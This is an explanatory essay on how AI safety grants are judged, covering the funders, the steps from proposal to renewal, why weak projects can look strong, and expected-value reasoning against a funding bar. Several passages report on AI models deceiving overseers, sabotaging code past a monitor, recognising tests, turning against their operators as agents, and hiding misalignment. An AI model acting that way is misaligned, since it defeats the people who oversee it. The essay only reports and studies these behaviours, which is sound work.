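# Judging grants to AI safety organisations: why it is hard and how funders have tried to do it

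## AI safety grants, the funders who make them and the steps from proposal to renewal

AI safety is the field of research, policy work and training that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, written for the field's largest funder, Berger and Oehlsen name the dangers that concern them most: people using AI to design biological weapons or entrench a dictatorship, humans losing control of AI systems that act on their own, and military or political change too fast for institutions to adapt to. Some people who work on these problems are employed by AI companies or governments. Many others work in universities, think tanks and small nonprofits that have little to sell, and they depend on grants, which are sums of money that a funder gives for a stated purpose without expecting repayment or a share of the proceeds.

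A *grantmaker* investigates possible grants and recommends or decides which to make. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) estimates that the field has perhaps 30 to 60 of them. Their task is hard because AI safety grants are meant to help prevent a disaster, and nobody can yet observe whether most projects make one less likely.

### What the grants pay for

Technical researchers look for ways to make AI systems trustworthy, or to find out that they are not. Much of this work consists of *evaluations*, which test what a model can do (such as help a novice make a pathogen or break into a network) and whether it deceives the people overseeing it. Other researchers try to understand a model's internal workings, or to build safeguards that hold even if the model is working against its users. Grants pay for salaries and computing time, and can be large. Two grantmakers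 recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory that works on such safeguards, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

Policy work covers think tanks, safety standards, draft laws and research on how countries might coordinate. Training programmes bring new people into the field through fellowships, courses and paid periods of study. The best-known is MATS, which now takes around 100 people at a time.

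A grant for any of this work can be a project grant, which pays for a particular plan, or *general support*, which an organisation can spend as it sees fit. Nearly every award listed in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* is labelled general support. With a project grant, the grantmaker can ask whether the plan is sound, but with general support she is betting on the people and on plans they have not made yet.

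### Who gives the money and who decides

Open Philanthropy entered the field in 2015, when few other philanthropists were interested, and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025. More than $200 million of that came from other donors, according to its chief executive's letter. Its own staff choose the AI safety grants.

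The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, with the help of outside evaluators it calls recommenders. In the 2025 round, twelve recommenders estimated how much good each additional dollar would do at each applicant. Tallinn specified how much he wanted to defer to each recommender, software combined his settings with their estimates, and he could still adjust the result. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, about 86% of the money went to AI.

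From 2017 until this year, small and early projects usually applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, which made grants from public donations. Its part-time managers spent most of their working time on the kind of work they funded. They announced its closure in August 2026. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* gives two reasons: the managers had other work that felt more valuable to them, and many of the grants they liked best carried the most legal risk for the charity that housed the fund. The managers will still direct up to three-quarters of the remaining money, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a new platform on which evaluators recommend grants and several funders share the cost. The rest will provide initial funding for the Transformative AI Fund, a successor with full-time staff.

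Longview Philanthropy mostly advises wealthy donors, who then decide for themselves, but it also runs its own funds. Manifund is a website where anyone can read the proposals. It distributes part of its money through *regranting*, in which chosen individuals get a budget and make grants on their own judgment. Both descriptions come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), whose figures are often best guesses from public information.

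Governments also fund AI safety research. The UK government's AI Security Institute leads the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems act as intended and draws on a team of expert advisers. The UK government's *The Alignment Project* lists the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic among the project's backers. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Companies that build the most advanced AI systems are therefore paying for part of the research on whether such systems are safe.

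| Funder | Whose money | Latest sum available | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mostly Good Ventures | $351M in 2025 for technical safety, security and field-building; over $1B expected in 2026 | Coefficient Giving |
| Longview Philanthropy | Donors it advises | Over $60M in 2025 | *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn | $34.33M recommended in 2025, all causes | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
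| Alignment Project | Governments, companies, foundations | £27M for about 60 projects, first round, February 2026 | UK government |
| Manifund | Various donors | $6M in 2025, across 234 grants | *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* |

There is no comparable recent figure for the Long-Term Future Fund. EA Funds, which ran it, says the fund made more than 820 grants over its lifetime, worth just under $35 million in total. Coefficient Giving committed ten times that amount in August 2026 alone.

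### One grant from first contact to renewal

Suppose two researchers want $300,000 to spend a year testing whether one AI model can catch another secretly sabotaging the software it is writing. This would be a small grant for Coefficient Giving. The Transformative AI Fund typically gives less than $150,000 and would rarely give more than $300,000.

The pair might answer a *request for proposals* (RFP), a public call that describes the work a funder wants and invites applications. One RFP, Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, closed in October 2026. The first application was meant to take under an hour, and the foundation aimed to reply within four weeks and make a final decision within eight. Judging the applications that arrive is called *passive grantmaking*. In *active grantmaking*, the grantmaker seeks out people and starts projects, and might have persuaded the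 pair to leave their jobs. At first contact, the researchers know how their pilot experiments went, what other offers they have and which funders have already turned them down, while the grantmaker has only a page or two of text. She knows things they don't, such as what else is in the queue and where *the bar* is, meaning the value per dollar of the weakest grant her funder would still make.

Next, a screener reads the proposals quickly and rejects those that are outside the funder's remit or plainly too weak. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues report that the Long-Term Future Fund accepted 37.4% of all applications between January 2022 and April 2023, and 50% of those that passed screening, which implies that screening removed about one in four. The screener knows little beyond what the applicants wrote, so her decision rests partly on their *grant-seeking skill*, the ability to win funding as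 distinct from doing valuable work, and on the project's *legibility*, how easily an outsider can see and check its merits. The invented pair have a published paper and a well-known former employer, and they pass screening.

During the investigation the grantmaker interviews the two applicants, reads their earlier work, calls people who know them and goes over the budget. She wants to understand their *theory of change*, the steps by which the project is supposed to lead to the outcome the funder wants. Here the tests would have to expose weak monitoring, AI companies would have to read the results and improve their monitoring, and the improved monitoring would one day have to stop something dangerous. She also estimates the grant's *counterfactual value*, the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it. If an AI company is going to run the same tests next spring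 anyway, most of that value disappears.

She can also change the proposal. Hazell, who worked at Coefficient Giving for two and a half years, calls it a misconception that grantmakers only accept or reject proposals. He says they can also ask for a different budget, suggest a hire, change the length of the grant or tie later money to milestones. In this case the grantmaker persuades the pair to drop a planned policy paper and holds back $120,000 until their test environment works. By now she knows more about the project than anyone else at the funder, but less than the applicants.

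The grantmaker then writes a recommendation setting out the case for the grant and her doubts about it, and a senior colleague approves or refuses it. At Coefficient Giving, a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the investigator. The process can be very quick, and the organisation approved $10 million for a new institute, meant to draw top mathematicians into AI safety, 12 days after the first conversation. The approver usually knows the project mainly through the written recommendation, which comes from someone who is by then also arguing for the grant. Hazell observes that a grant can look obvious to someone who has spent months in a sub-area but not to a chief executive, so part of the grantmaker's job is to argue for it.

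Before the funder pays, legal and operations staff check whether it may lawfully send the money. The two researchers have no charity of their own, so an existing one, called a *fiscal sponsor*, receives the $300,000 and administers it for them. This arrangement is common. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list, for example, the award to AI Safety Camp, a training programme, goes to a charity named Ashgro. These staff learn a lot about contracts and tax status but almost nothing about the research.

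A year later the pair send the grantmaker a report with a paper, some code and an account of the spending. They know which experiments they abandoned and how confident they are in the paper's findings, but the grantmaker has to rely on what they and others in the field tell her. None of them knows whether the work has made a catastrophe less likely.

If grantees apply for renewal, the funder can judge them on their conduct over the past year. Renewals can also be far larger than the grants before them. Coefficient Giving's latest grant to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, is $68 million over three years, more than double its support over the previous four. MATS began as a students' side project with a $250,000 grant in 2019, and its first cohort had five fellows. Such cases are the argument for *hits-based giving*, which accepts that most grants will fail in return for a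 few very large successes. EA Funds tells its donors to expect little or nothing from most of the Transformative AI Fund's grants.

### What a funder of malaria nets can count

The same $300,000 could buy roughly 124,000 mosquito nets. A running counter on the page of the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) stood at $1.143 billion raised and 473.7 million nets funded, or about $2.40 a net. The counter also shows 852.7 million people protected, which is exactly 1.8 times the number of nets because the charity calculates that figure from the nets it funds.

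The calculation can go further, because randomised trials have measured how much nets reduce child deaths and health surveys show how many children die in a given region. Multiplying these figures gives an estimate of deaths averted. People argue over the parts of this estimate, but they can check each part against data. GiveWell, which evaluates charities this way, can therefore state its bar as a number, which in November 2025 was eight times a fixed benchmark of good done per dollar. In its account of its AI work, Coefficient Giving refers to grants "clearly above our bar" but gives no figure.

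Coefficient Giving funds both kinds of work, so temperament does not explain the contrast. It has supported the Against Malaria Foundation for 15 years, and in 2026 it committed $1 billion to the programmes that GiveWell recommends (GiveWell, *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment*, 2026). In AI safety, funders may not even know whether an effect is good or bad, a problem called *sign uncertainty*. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads governance grantmaking at Coefficient Giving, asked in 2020 whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would reduce catastrophic risk, or increase it by favouring countries with lower safety standards. Berger and Oehlsen quote the question to explain why their organisation began by funding research, institutions and training. Funders can count papers and trained researchers as easily as nets, but nobody has measured how much each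 additional paper reduces catastrophic risk, as trials have measured the effect of nets.

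## Why weak AI safety projects can look as good as strong ones

A grantmaker who cannot measure a project's effect on catastrophic risk has to judge it by the plan, the papers, the applicants' reputation and the opinion of people in the field. A useless project can score well on all of these. This can happen for four reasons, which call for different remedies.

### Nobody can yet check the answer

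Many cancer drugs that look good in the laboratory fail in patients. Researchers find this out through clinical trials, in which some patients get the drug, others do not, and doctors count who survives. A trial provides a *ground-truth signal*, an observation that shows whether the thing people care about has happened, whatever anyone thinks of the research behind it. Alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems act as intended, has no such signal for its most important question, which is whether people will keep control of future AI systems more capable than humans.

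The two invented researchers want to know whether one model can catch another sabotaging software. Suppose their monitor catches 95% of the sabotage they plant. Their paper would look the same whether the monitor would also catch a future model that meant to do harm, or would miss it because real sabotage is less clumsy than the sabotage they planted.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, has stated the difficulty forcefully. His *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists 43 points about why artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at or above human level across most tasks, is likely to kill everyone. One point is that human approval cannot establish whether a system's output was aligned, because a system can also win approval by deceiving the people who give it. Another is that some problems may first appear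 when a system can actually overpower its operators. Researchers can imitate that situation with a weaker model, but he expects the fixes they find there to fail in the real one.

People who reject Yudkowsky's conclusions accept much of this. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano observes that people usually solve technical problems by building things and fixing what fails. He writes that companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so failures will not force them to solve it until too late. He adds that the field will have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning for some of the highest-level questions. According to *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022), eight members of Google DeepMind's alignment team rated Yudkowsky's points, and the lack of ground truth was among those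 they agreed with most.

### Experts disagree about what the problem is

AI safety researchers disagree about which failures are likely, and therefore about what would count as progress, whereas oncologists agree on what a cure would be. Many AI experts outside the field doubt that it studies a real problem. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) notes that they are often sceptical of research on alignment and catastrophic risk.

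Insiders disagree widely about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. In a September 2021 chat, published as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, Yudkowsky called Chris Olah, a leading interpretability researcher, exceptional for being on a path to anything important, but predicted that he would get "far too little done far too late". He thought researchers would have interesting pictures of a network's attention patterns when they needed to know whether the system was plotting to kill them. Christiano considers Yudkowsky unreasonably pessimistic about interpretability and mostly ignorant of the current state of the field. The DeepMind group concluded that it should expand its own interpretability work. If these referees assessed the same application for an interpretability grant, they could give it three different scores without any of them misreading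 it.

By early 2026 some researchers doubted that the field needed much more alignment research. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work and thought current strategies would be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%.

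A grant for speculative theory is close to worthless if Garriga-Alonso is right, but may be one of the few worth making if Yudkowsky is. A weak project can therefore get a good review if its referee happens to share its view of the problem. A referee with a different view can just as easily underrate a strong project, a difficulty Open Philanthropy met when it had outside experts review MIRI's papers.

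### Few people can judge, and many of them know the applicants

If the world has only 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers, each subfield has a handful at most. Hazell warns prospective grantmakers that they will cover a broad area and have to defer to others a decent amount. The people they defer to tend to work in the same small field as the applicants. They may have shared an office or written papers with applicants, and some will apply to the same funder next year.

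The 2021 chat contains an example. An anonymous participant explained that Redwood Research, then a couple of months old, meant to run the experiments that "Paul+Ajeya+Eliezer" would all consider obviously valuable. Ajeya Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, whose grantmakers have since backed Redwood heavily. This was not improper, and because the three disagree about so much, their agreement is a better endorsement than most new organisations have. But if the participant's description was right, Redwood chose its agenda partly because someone at the funder already believed in it, so the funder's later enthusiasm is not independent evidence that the agenda is good.

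Using only reviewers with no connection to the applicants would remove this problem, but the funder would lose most of its informed advice. Colleagues know whether an applicant finishes projects and whether the applicant's results hold up when someone else runs the code.

### Applicants learn what funders reward

Researchers whose salaries depend on grants study how to get them. They read lists of past awards, borrow successful proposals from friends and pick up the vocabulary. Hazell, a grantmaker, found that he had to word his messages carefully because recipients can give a clumsy email more weight than he intended. A public call for proposals could redirect many projects in the same way that a stray remark could redirect one.

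Some of this learning improves the work, since an applicant who has to write out a theory of change may notice a missing step. But much of it only makes the project easier for funders to understand, without making it more valuable. For example, a new benchmark with a table of scores is easy to understand whether or not a high score makes any system safer.

Valuable work can also be hard to recognise. MIRI spent years looking for a coherent mathematical description of an agent that would let people shut it down, and failed. Yudkowsky takes the failure as evidence that the problem is very hard. Christiano thinks it is weak evidence of that, because MIRI would probably also fail at most problems that established fields routinely solve. A grantmaker looking at several years without a result has to choose between those readings and a third, that the approach was never any good.

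Some people's ability is also easier to see than others'. The MIRI list warns against paying acknowledged geniuses from other fields $5 million each to work on alignment. Their brilliance is obvious because people in their own fields can quickly check which results are right, and they may do less well where nobody can. Yudkowsky concedes that gifted people who are young, interested and well read have better odds than someone chosen at random. Coefficient Giving has bet against the stronger form of his warning with its new institute for mathematicians. One of the DeepMind researchers was not sure about the warning and asked what anyone had tried.

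### How polished applications change the odds

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a funder receives 1,000 proposals and 100 of them are valuable. Its reviewer approves 80 of the valuable proposals (80%) and 180 of the other 900 (20%). Of the 260 grants she approves, 31% are valuable. Choosing at random would have given about 10%, so her judgment has roughly tripled the share.

Now suppose the weaker applicants learn to write like the stronger ones, and she approves 60% of their proposals. She still approves the same 80 valuable projects, but she also approves 540 others, so the share of approved projects that are valuable falls to 13% and most of the benefit of having a reviewer is lost.

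In general, if *p* is the share of proposals that are valuable, *a* the approval rate for those and *b* the approval rate for the rest, then the valuable share of approved grants is *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*). For a given pool of proposals, this share depends only on the ratio of *a* to *b*, which is 4 in the first case and 1.33 in the second.

| Case, with 100 valuable proposals in 1,000 | Valuable ones approved | Others approved | Valuable share of grants |
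|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer sees through most weak proposals | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| Weak applicants become skilled at applying | 80 | 540 | 13% |
| Strong applicants become skilled too | 95 | 540 | 15% |
| Weak applicants are skilled, and valuable work is hard to explain | 40 | 540 | 7% |

In the last row, the reviewer does worse than a lottery. This happens whenever she approves polished weak proposals more often than valuable obscure ones, which she can do even if she is careful and the applicants are honest.

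A fixed budget makes the damage worse. If the funder can afford only 260 grants and picks them at random from the 620 approved in the second case, it will fund about 34 valuable projects instead of 80. Strong applicants lose funding even though the reviewer rates them as highly as before.

A funder cannot tell from its own records what share of its grants went to valuable projects. The Long-Term Future Fund accepted 37.4% of its applications over one period. Suppose its managers approved 80% of the valuable ones. If 10% of all applications were valuable, then 21% of the grants went to valuable projects. If 40% were valuable, then 86% did. Both scenarios fit the same acceptance rate, and telling them apart would require knowing which projects turned out to be valuable.

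### Deception, self-deception and drift

Some applicants deliberately deceive funders, for example by inventing a collaborator or hiding a failed pilot experiment. Hazell met less of this than he expected. He writes that the vast majority of the people he dealt with were relatively honest and well-intentioned, although "there are grifters out there" and a grantmaker has to learn to spot them. This is one person's experience at one funder, and grantmakers don't find out about the applicants who fool them, but it is still a reason to think that outright fraud accounts for only a small part of the problem.

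Self-deception is harder to catch. An applicant may have spent two years on a method that stops a small model from lying, and may sincerely believe that it will work on large ones. Yudkowsky argues that in most fields optimistic newcomers eventually fail and become more cautious, but that in this one the first decisive failure may kill everybody, so nobody gets to learn from it. One of the DeepMind researchers mostly disagreed that people are this optimistic, and gave drug regulators as an example of how risk-averse people generally are. Calling the applicant's referees will not help the grantmaker much, because they will truthfully report that he is honest. She would do better to ask him which result would make him give up the method, and see whether he has an answer.

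*Drift* can happen without anyone believing anything false. Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that many alignment projects make no progress on the key difficulties, and one of his explanations is that people gravitate to the most tractable research without being too picky about which problems it helps with. Suppose a researcher sets out to learn how people could oversee systems smarter than themselves. Three grants later she is running tests on current models, because that made each renewal easier to justify. Her applications were honest and her projects competent, so a grantmaker who reads one proposal at a time will find no fault with them. The loss becomes visible only when someone looks at what the whole field has stopped working on.

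### Yudkowsky's case against funding the field

In the 2021 chat and the 2022 list, Yudkowsky combines several of these difficulties into an argument that money for AI safety mostly buys publishable papers. It has five premises:

- No observation available today shows whether a piece of work would help with a dangerously capable system.
- Researchers like projects that they know will succeed and lead to a paper, which in his view rules out all real research at the start.
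- The real problems are out of reach, so the field has come to consist almost entirely of people who work on problems where they can appear to succeed.
- The field has no means of recognising real progress if it took place.
- Funders cannot recognise it either, unless he stands over their shoulders and evaluates everything for them.

Yudkowsky concluded in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* that spending more money on the problem "just produces more low-quality work". The MIRI list goes further, saying that a billion dollars would produce mostly noise that would drown out what little progress others were making, so the funding would do harm as well as being wasted. Spending a billion dollars was hypothetical in 2022, but Coefficient Giving expects to spend more than that in 2026.

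Newcomers to AI safety learn the field from typical papers, and funders ask the researchers who write those papers to referee proposals. If most work is weak, it could become the standard by which referees judge everything else, and good researchers could have trouble finding each other.

Yudkowsky does think some people can tell good work from bad, since he does it himself. In the chat he praised work by Olah, Stuart Armstrong and Jessica Taylor, and said Christiano was one of the few people even trying to have foundational ideas, though he considered all of Christiano's ideas wrong. His argument therefore rests heavily on his own judgment of everyone else's research. As a partial remedy, he suggests promising large payments afterwards to anyone who produces good work, and keeping these separate from advances to people who might produce it. Paying for results would remove the reward for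 a persuasive proposal. But someone would still have to recognise the good work, and by his account hardly anyone can.

### Which premises the replies touch

Christiano's main reply disputes the first premise, about observation. He accepts that people have to get alignment right on the first attempt that really matters, but argues that they can learn from experiments before then. Researchers can tell whether they are making progress on small-scale models of alignment failures, interpretability standards they cannot yet meet and theoretical questions they cannot yet answer. He also thinks they can study in advance how a system might behave well in order to deceive its developers.

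He remarked that checking is much easier than producing in virtually every area of research and development. He was writing about whether people could check research done by AI systems, but if he is right, a grantmaker need not be able to do the research to judge it. I would not put much weight on this for grants, however.

Checking that a result is correct is easier than checking that it matters. A reader can verify every line of a proof about systems that accept being shut down and still not know whether any real system will satisfy the proof's assumptions.

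Christiano mostly agrees with Yudkowsky about researchers' incentives, as his remark about tractable research shows. An anonymous participant in the 2021 chat objected that people solve big problems by solving many small ones. Yudkowsky answered that he also valued small steps taken over decades, but expected less time and a harder problem. Their disagreement about which research deserves money therefore depends on a forecast about AI that no grant proposal can settle.

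The DeepMind alignment team members largely agreed that there is no ground truth and that some problems appear only in dangerous conditions, although some added that researchers can create similar problems in safe ones. Yudkowsky's claim that the field is unproductive on the problems that matter was among the claims that divided them most, and two of the eight said it was unclear or that they could not evaluate it. The claim is also a criticism of their own profession. Most rejected his suggestion that a useful researcher must be able to think of all the arguments unaided. If they are right, more people can learn to do good work than he supposes, and probably more can learn to judge it.

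Hazell's experience of honest applicants touches none of the five premises. Yudkowsky's argument works just as well if every applicant is sincere.

### What tests on current models can show

The claim that the field cannot recognise progress has become harder to defend since 2022, at least for work on existing models. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, describes the new measurements in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) and considers *automated auditing* the best overall. In automated auditing, researchers give an AI agent a scenario to investigate, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web. The agent tries to get the model under test to misbehave, and a separate model judges the transcript.

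By this measure, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much more aligned than the two models the company released in May, and Opus 4.5, from November, did better still. In one category, where models acting as agents turn against the people they work for, misbehaviour fell to essentially zero after fairly simple additions to the training. Leike is describing his own employer's models, and he calls the method very imperfect. But it can produce results unwelcome to the company, such as the record rates of deception in early versions of Opus 4.

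Other kinds of work have their own measures. In *weak-to-strong generalisation*, researchers train a strong model on a weaker model's answers, to imitate people supervising a system smarter than they are. They then calculate the *performance gap recovered*. If the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model scores 75% when trained on the weak model's answers and 90% when trained on correct ones, the strong model has recovered half the gap. To test safeguards meant to hold against a hostile model, researchers can have AI systems attack them and count how many attacks succeed. Transformer describes "model organisms", real models in artificial settings where researchers can study misalignment and measure whether a remedy works.

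A grantmaker can ask the two researchers with the sabotage monitor how often it catches a model that is trying hard to evade it, and pay someone else to build the attacks. If the catch rate drops sharply under those attacks, she will know within months that the project is weaker than it looked. Yudkowsky's fourth and fifth premises are therefore too strong for research of this kind.

His first premise has held up better. A model may behave well because it recognises a test. Anthropic found and removed a set of training data that had made Opus 4.5 much more likely to recognise tests, and the model ended up less aware of tests and less misaligned. Leike infers that test awareness explains little of the improvement, though he cannot speak for other companies' models. The larger difficulty is that researchers could still read and understand what their models produced, which he called working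 "on easy mode". Once they cannot, he expects the work to feel like improving a score on a test that they can neither inspect nor fully trust. Transformer found that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research also think nobody has yet tested the oversight of systems smarter than people.

Better scores don't necessarily mean that people are safer, either. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that models have become more aligned on several measures as they became more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. In April 2026 a commenter on *reevaluating agi ruin in 2026* argued that the assurance Anthropic can justify from its own tests is falling, because the tests partly rely on models being unable to hide misalignment. The essay's author had not read the company's documents but thought this very possible. In *Alignment remains a hard,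 unsolved problem*, Hubinger writes that most current language models are pretty well aligned, but that alignment is still hard and unsolved.

Estimates of progress on the whole problem are still only guesses. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) suggests that the field may be 10% to 20% done, based partly on comparing its person-years of effort with those of projects such as the Apollo programme. Funders pay for effort, so such an estimate cannot show whether their money achieved anything.

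Leike also reports little progress on what he calls hard fuzzy tasks, which have no reliable way to score answers, although his team worked on them for much of 2025. Judging which research is worth doing is such a task, and it is most of a grantmaker's job. The new measurements help grantmakers assess some proposals far more than others. An applicant who wants to improve an auditing score can promise evidence within a year, while someone working on the oversight of systems that do not exist yet can promise much less, even if the work is worth more. A funder that demands the same evidence from both will nearly always choose the auditing project.

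## Stating what a grant should achieve and comparing it with other uses of the money

A grantmaker can ask the same questions about an auditing project and a speculative one, even though she can't expect the same evidence from both. She can ask what has to happen for the project to matter, how likely that is, how much success would be worth, and how much of that value would come about without her money. She can use the answers to estimate the grant's *expected value*, the average of the possible results weighted by how likely each one is. She can then compare this with what the money would do elsewhere.

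### Turning a theory of change into a number

She begins by writing the theory of change as a list of events that somebody could later check. For the two researchers with the sabotage monitor, suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that they build working tests. If they do, she sees a 50% chance that the tests expose a weakness in the monitoring that AI companies use, and if that happens, a 25% chance that some company fixes it. Multiplying these gives a 10% chance that all three events happen. She can multiply them only because each figure is the chance of that step if the earlier ones have succeeded.

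She can also see from the list what is most in doubt. A better experimental design might raise the 80% to 90%, but the overall figure would only rise to about 11%. Getting a company to agree beforehand to act on the findings might double the overall figure.

Next she subtracts what would have happened anyway. If there is a 6% chance that a company would fix the same weakness without the grant, the grant adds only four percentage points. In general:

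surplus = (*P*₁ − *P*₀) × *V* − *b* × *C*

Here *P*₁ is the probability of the outcome with the grant, *P*₀ the probability without it, *V* the value of the outcome, *C* the cost and *b* the bar. The grant is worth making if the surplus is positive. When the outcome is a quantity, such as a number of trained researchers, expected quantities replace the two probabilities.

*V* is the hardest term to estimate, because there are no data on how often better monitoring would stop something dangerous. A grantmaker can instead end the chain at an intermediate result, but she still has to judge what that result is worth.

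### A training programme with one doubtful input

Suppose a programme asks for $1 million to train 40 people in AI safety research. Setting the bar for funding at one unit of value per dollar makes the arithmetic easier. Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors, uses this convention in *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* (2026). All the figures below are invented except the 80%, which is roughly what MATS reports for its alumni.

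- 80% of the 40 participants, or 32 people, go on to work full-time in AI safety.
- A quarter of those, or 8 people, would not have done so without the programme.
- Each of the 8 stays for three years, which makes 24 extra years of work.
- Each extra year is worth 100,000 units, after deducting the person's salary and the value of whatever she would have done instead.

The grant then produces 2.4 million units for $1 million, which is 2.4 times the bar and a surplus of 1.4 million units. The table varies only the share of alumni who would not otherwise have entered the field.

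| Share who would not have entered otherwise | Extra people | Extra years of work | Value (units) | Surplus over the bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6 | 4.8 | 0.48M | −0.52M |
| 10% | 3.2 | 9.6 | 0.96M | −0.04M |
| 25% | 8 | 24 | 2.4M | +1.4M |
| 50% | 16 | 48 | 4.8M | +3.8M |

The programme can document the 80%, and will probably put it at the top of its application. But the decision depends on the share in the first column, which nobody observes. A selective programme may reach 80% because it admits people who would have entered the field anyway. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts the MATS admission rate at 4–7%. The grantmaker could narrow the range by finding out what happened to applicants the programme only just rejected.

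Small errors in the same direction also compound. If each of the four inputs in the list is 1.5 times its true value, the estimate is about five times too high, and a programme that appears to be worth 2.4 times the bar is really worth less than half the bar.

She also has to ask whether the programme would have found the money elsewhere. Suppose there is a 50% chance that another funder with the same bar would have paid. If that funder would have paid, her $1 million only frees the other funder's $1 million, which buys 1 million units elsewhere. Averaged over both possibilities, her grant is worth 1.7 million units, and the surplus falls from 1.4 million to 0.7 million.

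This reasoning tempts each funder to wait for the other. Muehlhauser (2017), in *Technical and Philosophical Questions That Might Affect Our Grantmaking*, describes two donors, Alice and Bob, who are each willing to fill a charity's whole funding gap, so each has a reason to hide their plans and let the other pay. Stein-Perlman considers it generally uncooperative to fund only what nobody else will. Waiting can also mean that the project never happens. In 80,000 Hours' career guide *Grantmaking for AI safety*, Catherine Brewer of Coefficient Giving recalls seed funding for two researchers who were leaving a major AI company. Both had other offers, and she thinks a slower funder would probably have lost them.

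### Where the bar comes from

To set a bar for grants, a funder needs a benchmark for the ordinary use of money. In 2017 Open Philanthropy used GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to very poor people and could absorb almost any sum. Muehlhauser wrote that staff were typically not excited to make a grant that looked about as good as a gift to GiveDirectly. As an example of a rough comparison, he cites the Center for Global Development, a think tank that had spent about $150 million in 15 years. Open Philanthropy thought that one or two of the think tank's initiatives had probably produced a few billion dollars of value for people in poor countries, so staff credited it with producing at least ten times as much value as it had spent.

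Coefficient Giving now wants each dollar it grants to help people over 2,000 times as much as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year, according to 80,000 Hours, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. If a dollar is worth 100 times as much to someone with a hundredth of the income, as is commonly assumed, this is over 20 times as good as giving the dollar to someone who lives on $500 a year.

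That makes the bar precise, but it doesn't show how to convert the value of a paper on AI oversight into the same unit. In 2017, Muehlhauser called his organisation's comparisons between causes very intuitive. 80,000 Hours reports that AI safety grantmakers still rely mostly on rules of thumb, gut feeling, talks with colleagues and the results of similar grants. They use calculations for smaller questions, such as how many people will attend a conference or whether a bill will pass.

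The bar also changes over time. In principle, Coefficient Giving shifts money between its funds until an extra dollar does about as much good in each. If its budget grows faster than the supply of good projects, it has to accept weaker ones and the bar falls. Alexander Berger, its chief executive, writes that many of its best grants were far above the bar, and that staff first had to recruit a founder or in effect build the organisation.

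### What a tenfold opportunity is worth

Stein-Perlman puts figures on the same idea. A grantmaker adds $9 million of value if she finds or creates a project worth ten times the bar and gets it $1 million that would otherwise have gone to something exactly at the bar. She adds $0.5 million by getting $1 million to a project worth 1.5 times the bar, or by stopping a $1 million grant to a project worth half the bar. One great find therefore adds as much value as 18 correct decisions about middling proposals, which is an argument for active grantmaking.

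The $9 million figure assumes that the project would go unfunded without her. If somebody else had a 90% chance of finding and funding it, her expected contribution would fall to $0.9 million. That is still more than she gains from a good decision near the bar, but less than twice as much. The figure also assumes that she can recognise a tenfold project when she sees one. Stein-Perlman warns that many of his views come from reasoning in advance rather than from experience.

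He makes numerical estimates whenever he can and gives them real weight in his decisions. He finds them most useful for comparing projects with different aims, such as improving the US government's handling of AI safety and getting technical research done. With a shared unit, his team has to say how much of one is worth how much of the other. But he believes that nobody outside his team works this way, and that most people are right not to. He writes that even mathematically minded people often produce terrible estimates, "much worse than mere intuition".

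The training programme shows how that can happen. A grantmaker who knows the field well might sense that all the participants would have entered it anyway, but still put 25% into a spreadsheet and get a respectable score of 2.4. Muehlhauser raised a related worry in 2017, that people who estimate a probability by introspection may not capture everything they know. Stein-Perlman recommends that most grantmakers use a simpler method, in which they keep a list of projects that seem about equally good, note how those projects compare with the bar, and compare each new proposal with the list.

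### The case for funding what experts doubt

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued in his 2016 essay *Hits-based Giving* that a funder who maximises expected value should be ready to fail most of the time. He wrote that Open Philanthropy would see two $1 million grants as equally promising if one was certain to prevent 500 premature deaths and the other had a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of achieving nothing. He added that it would support work that was more than 90% likely to fail.

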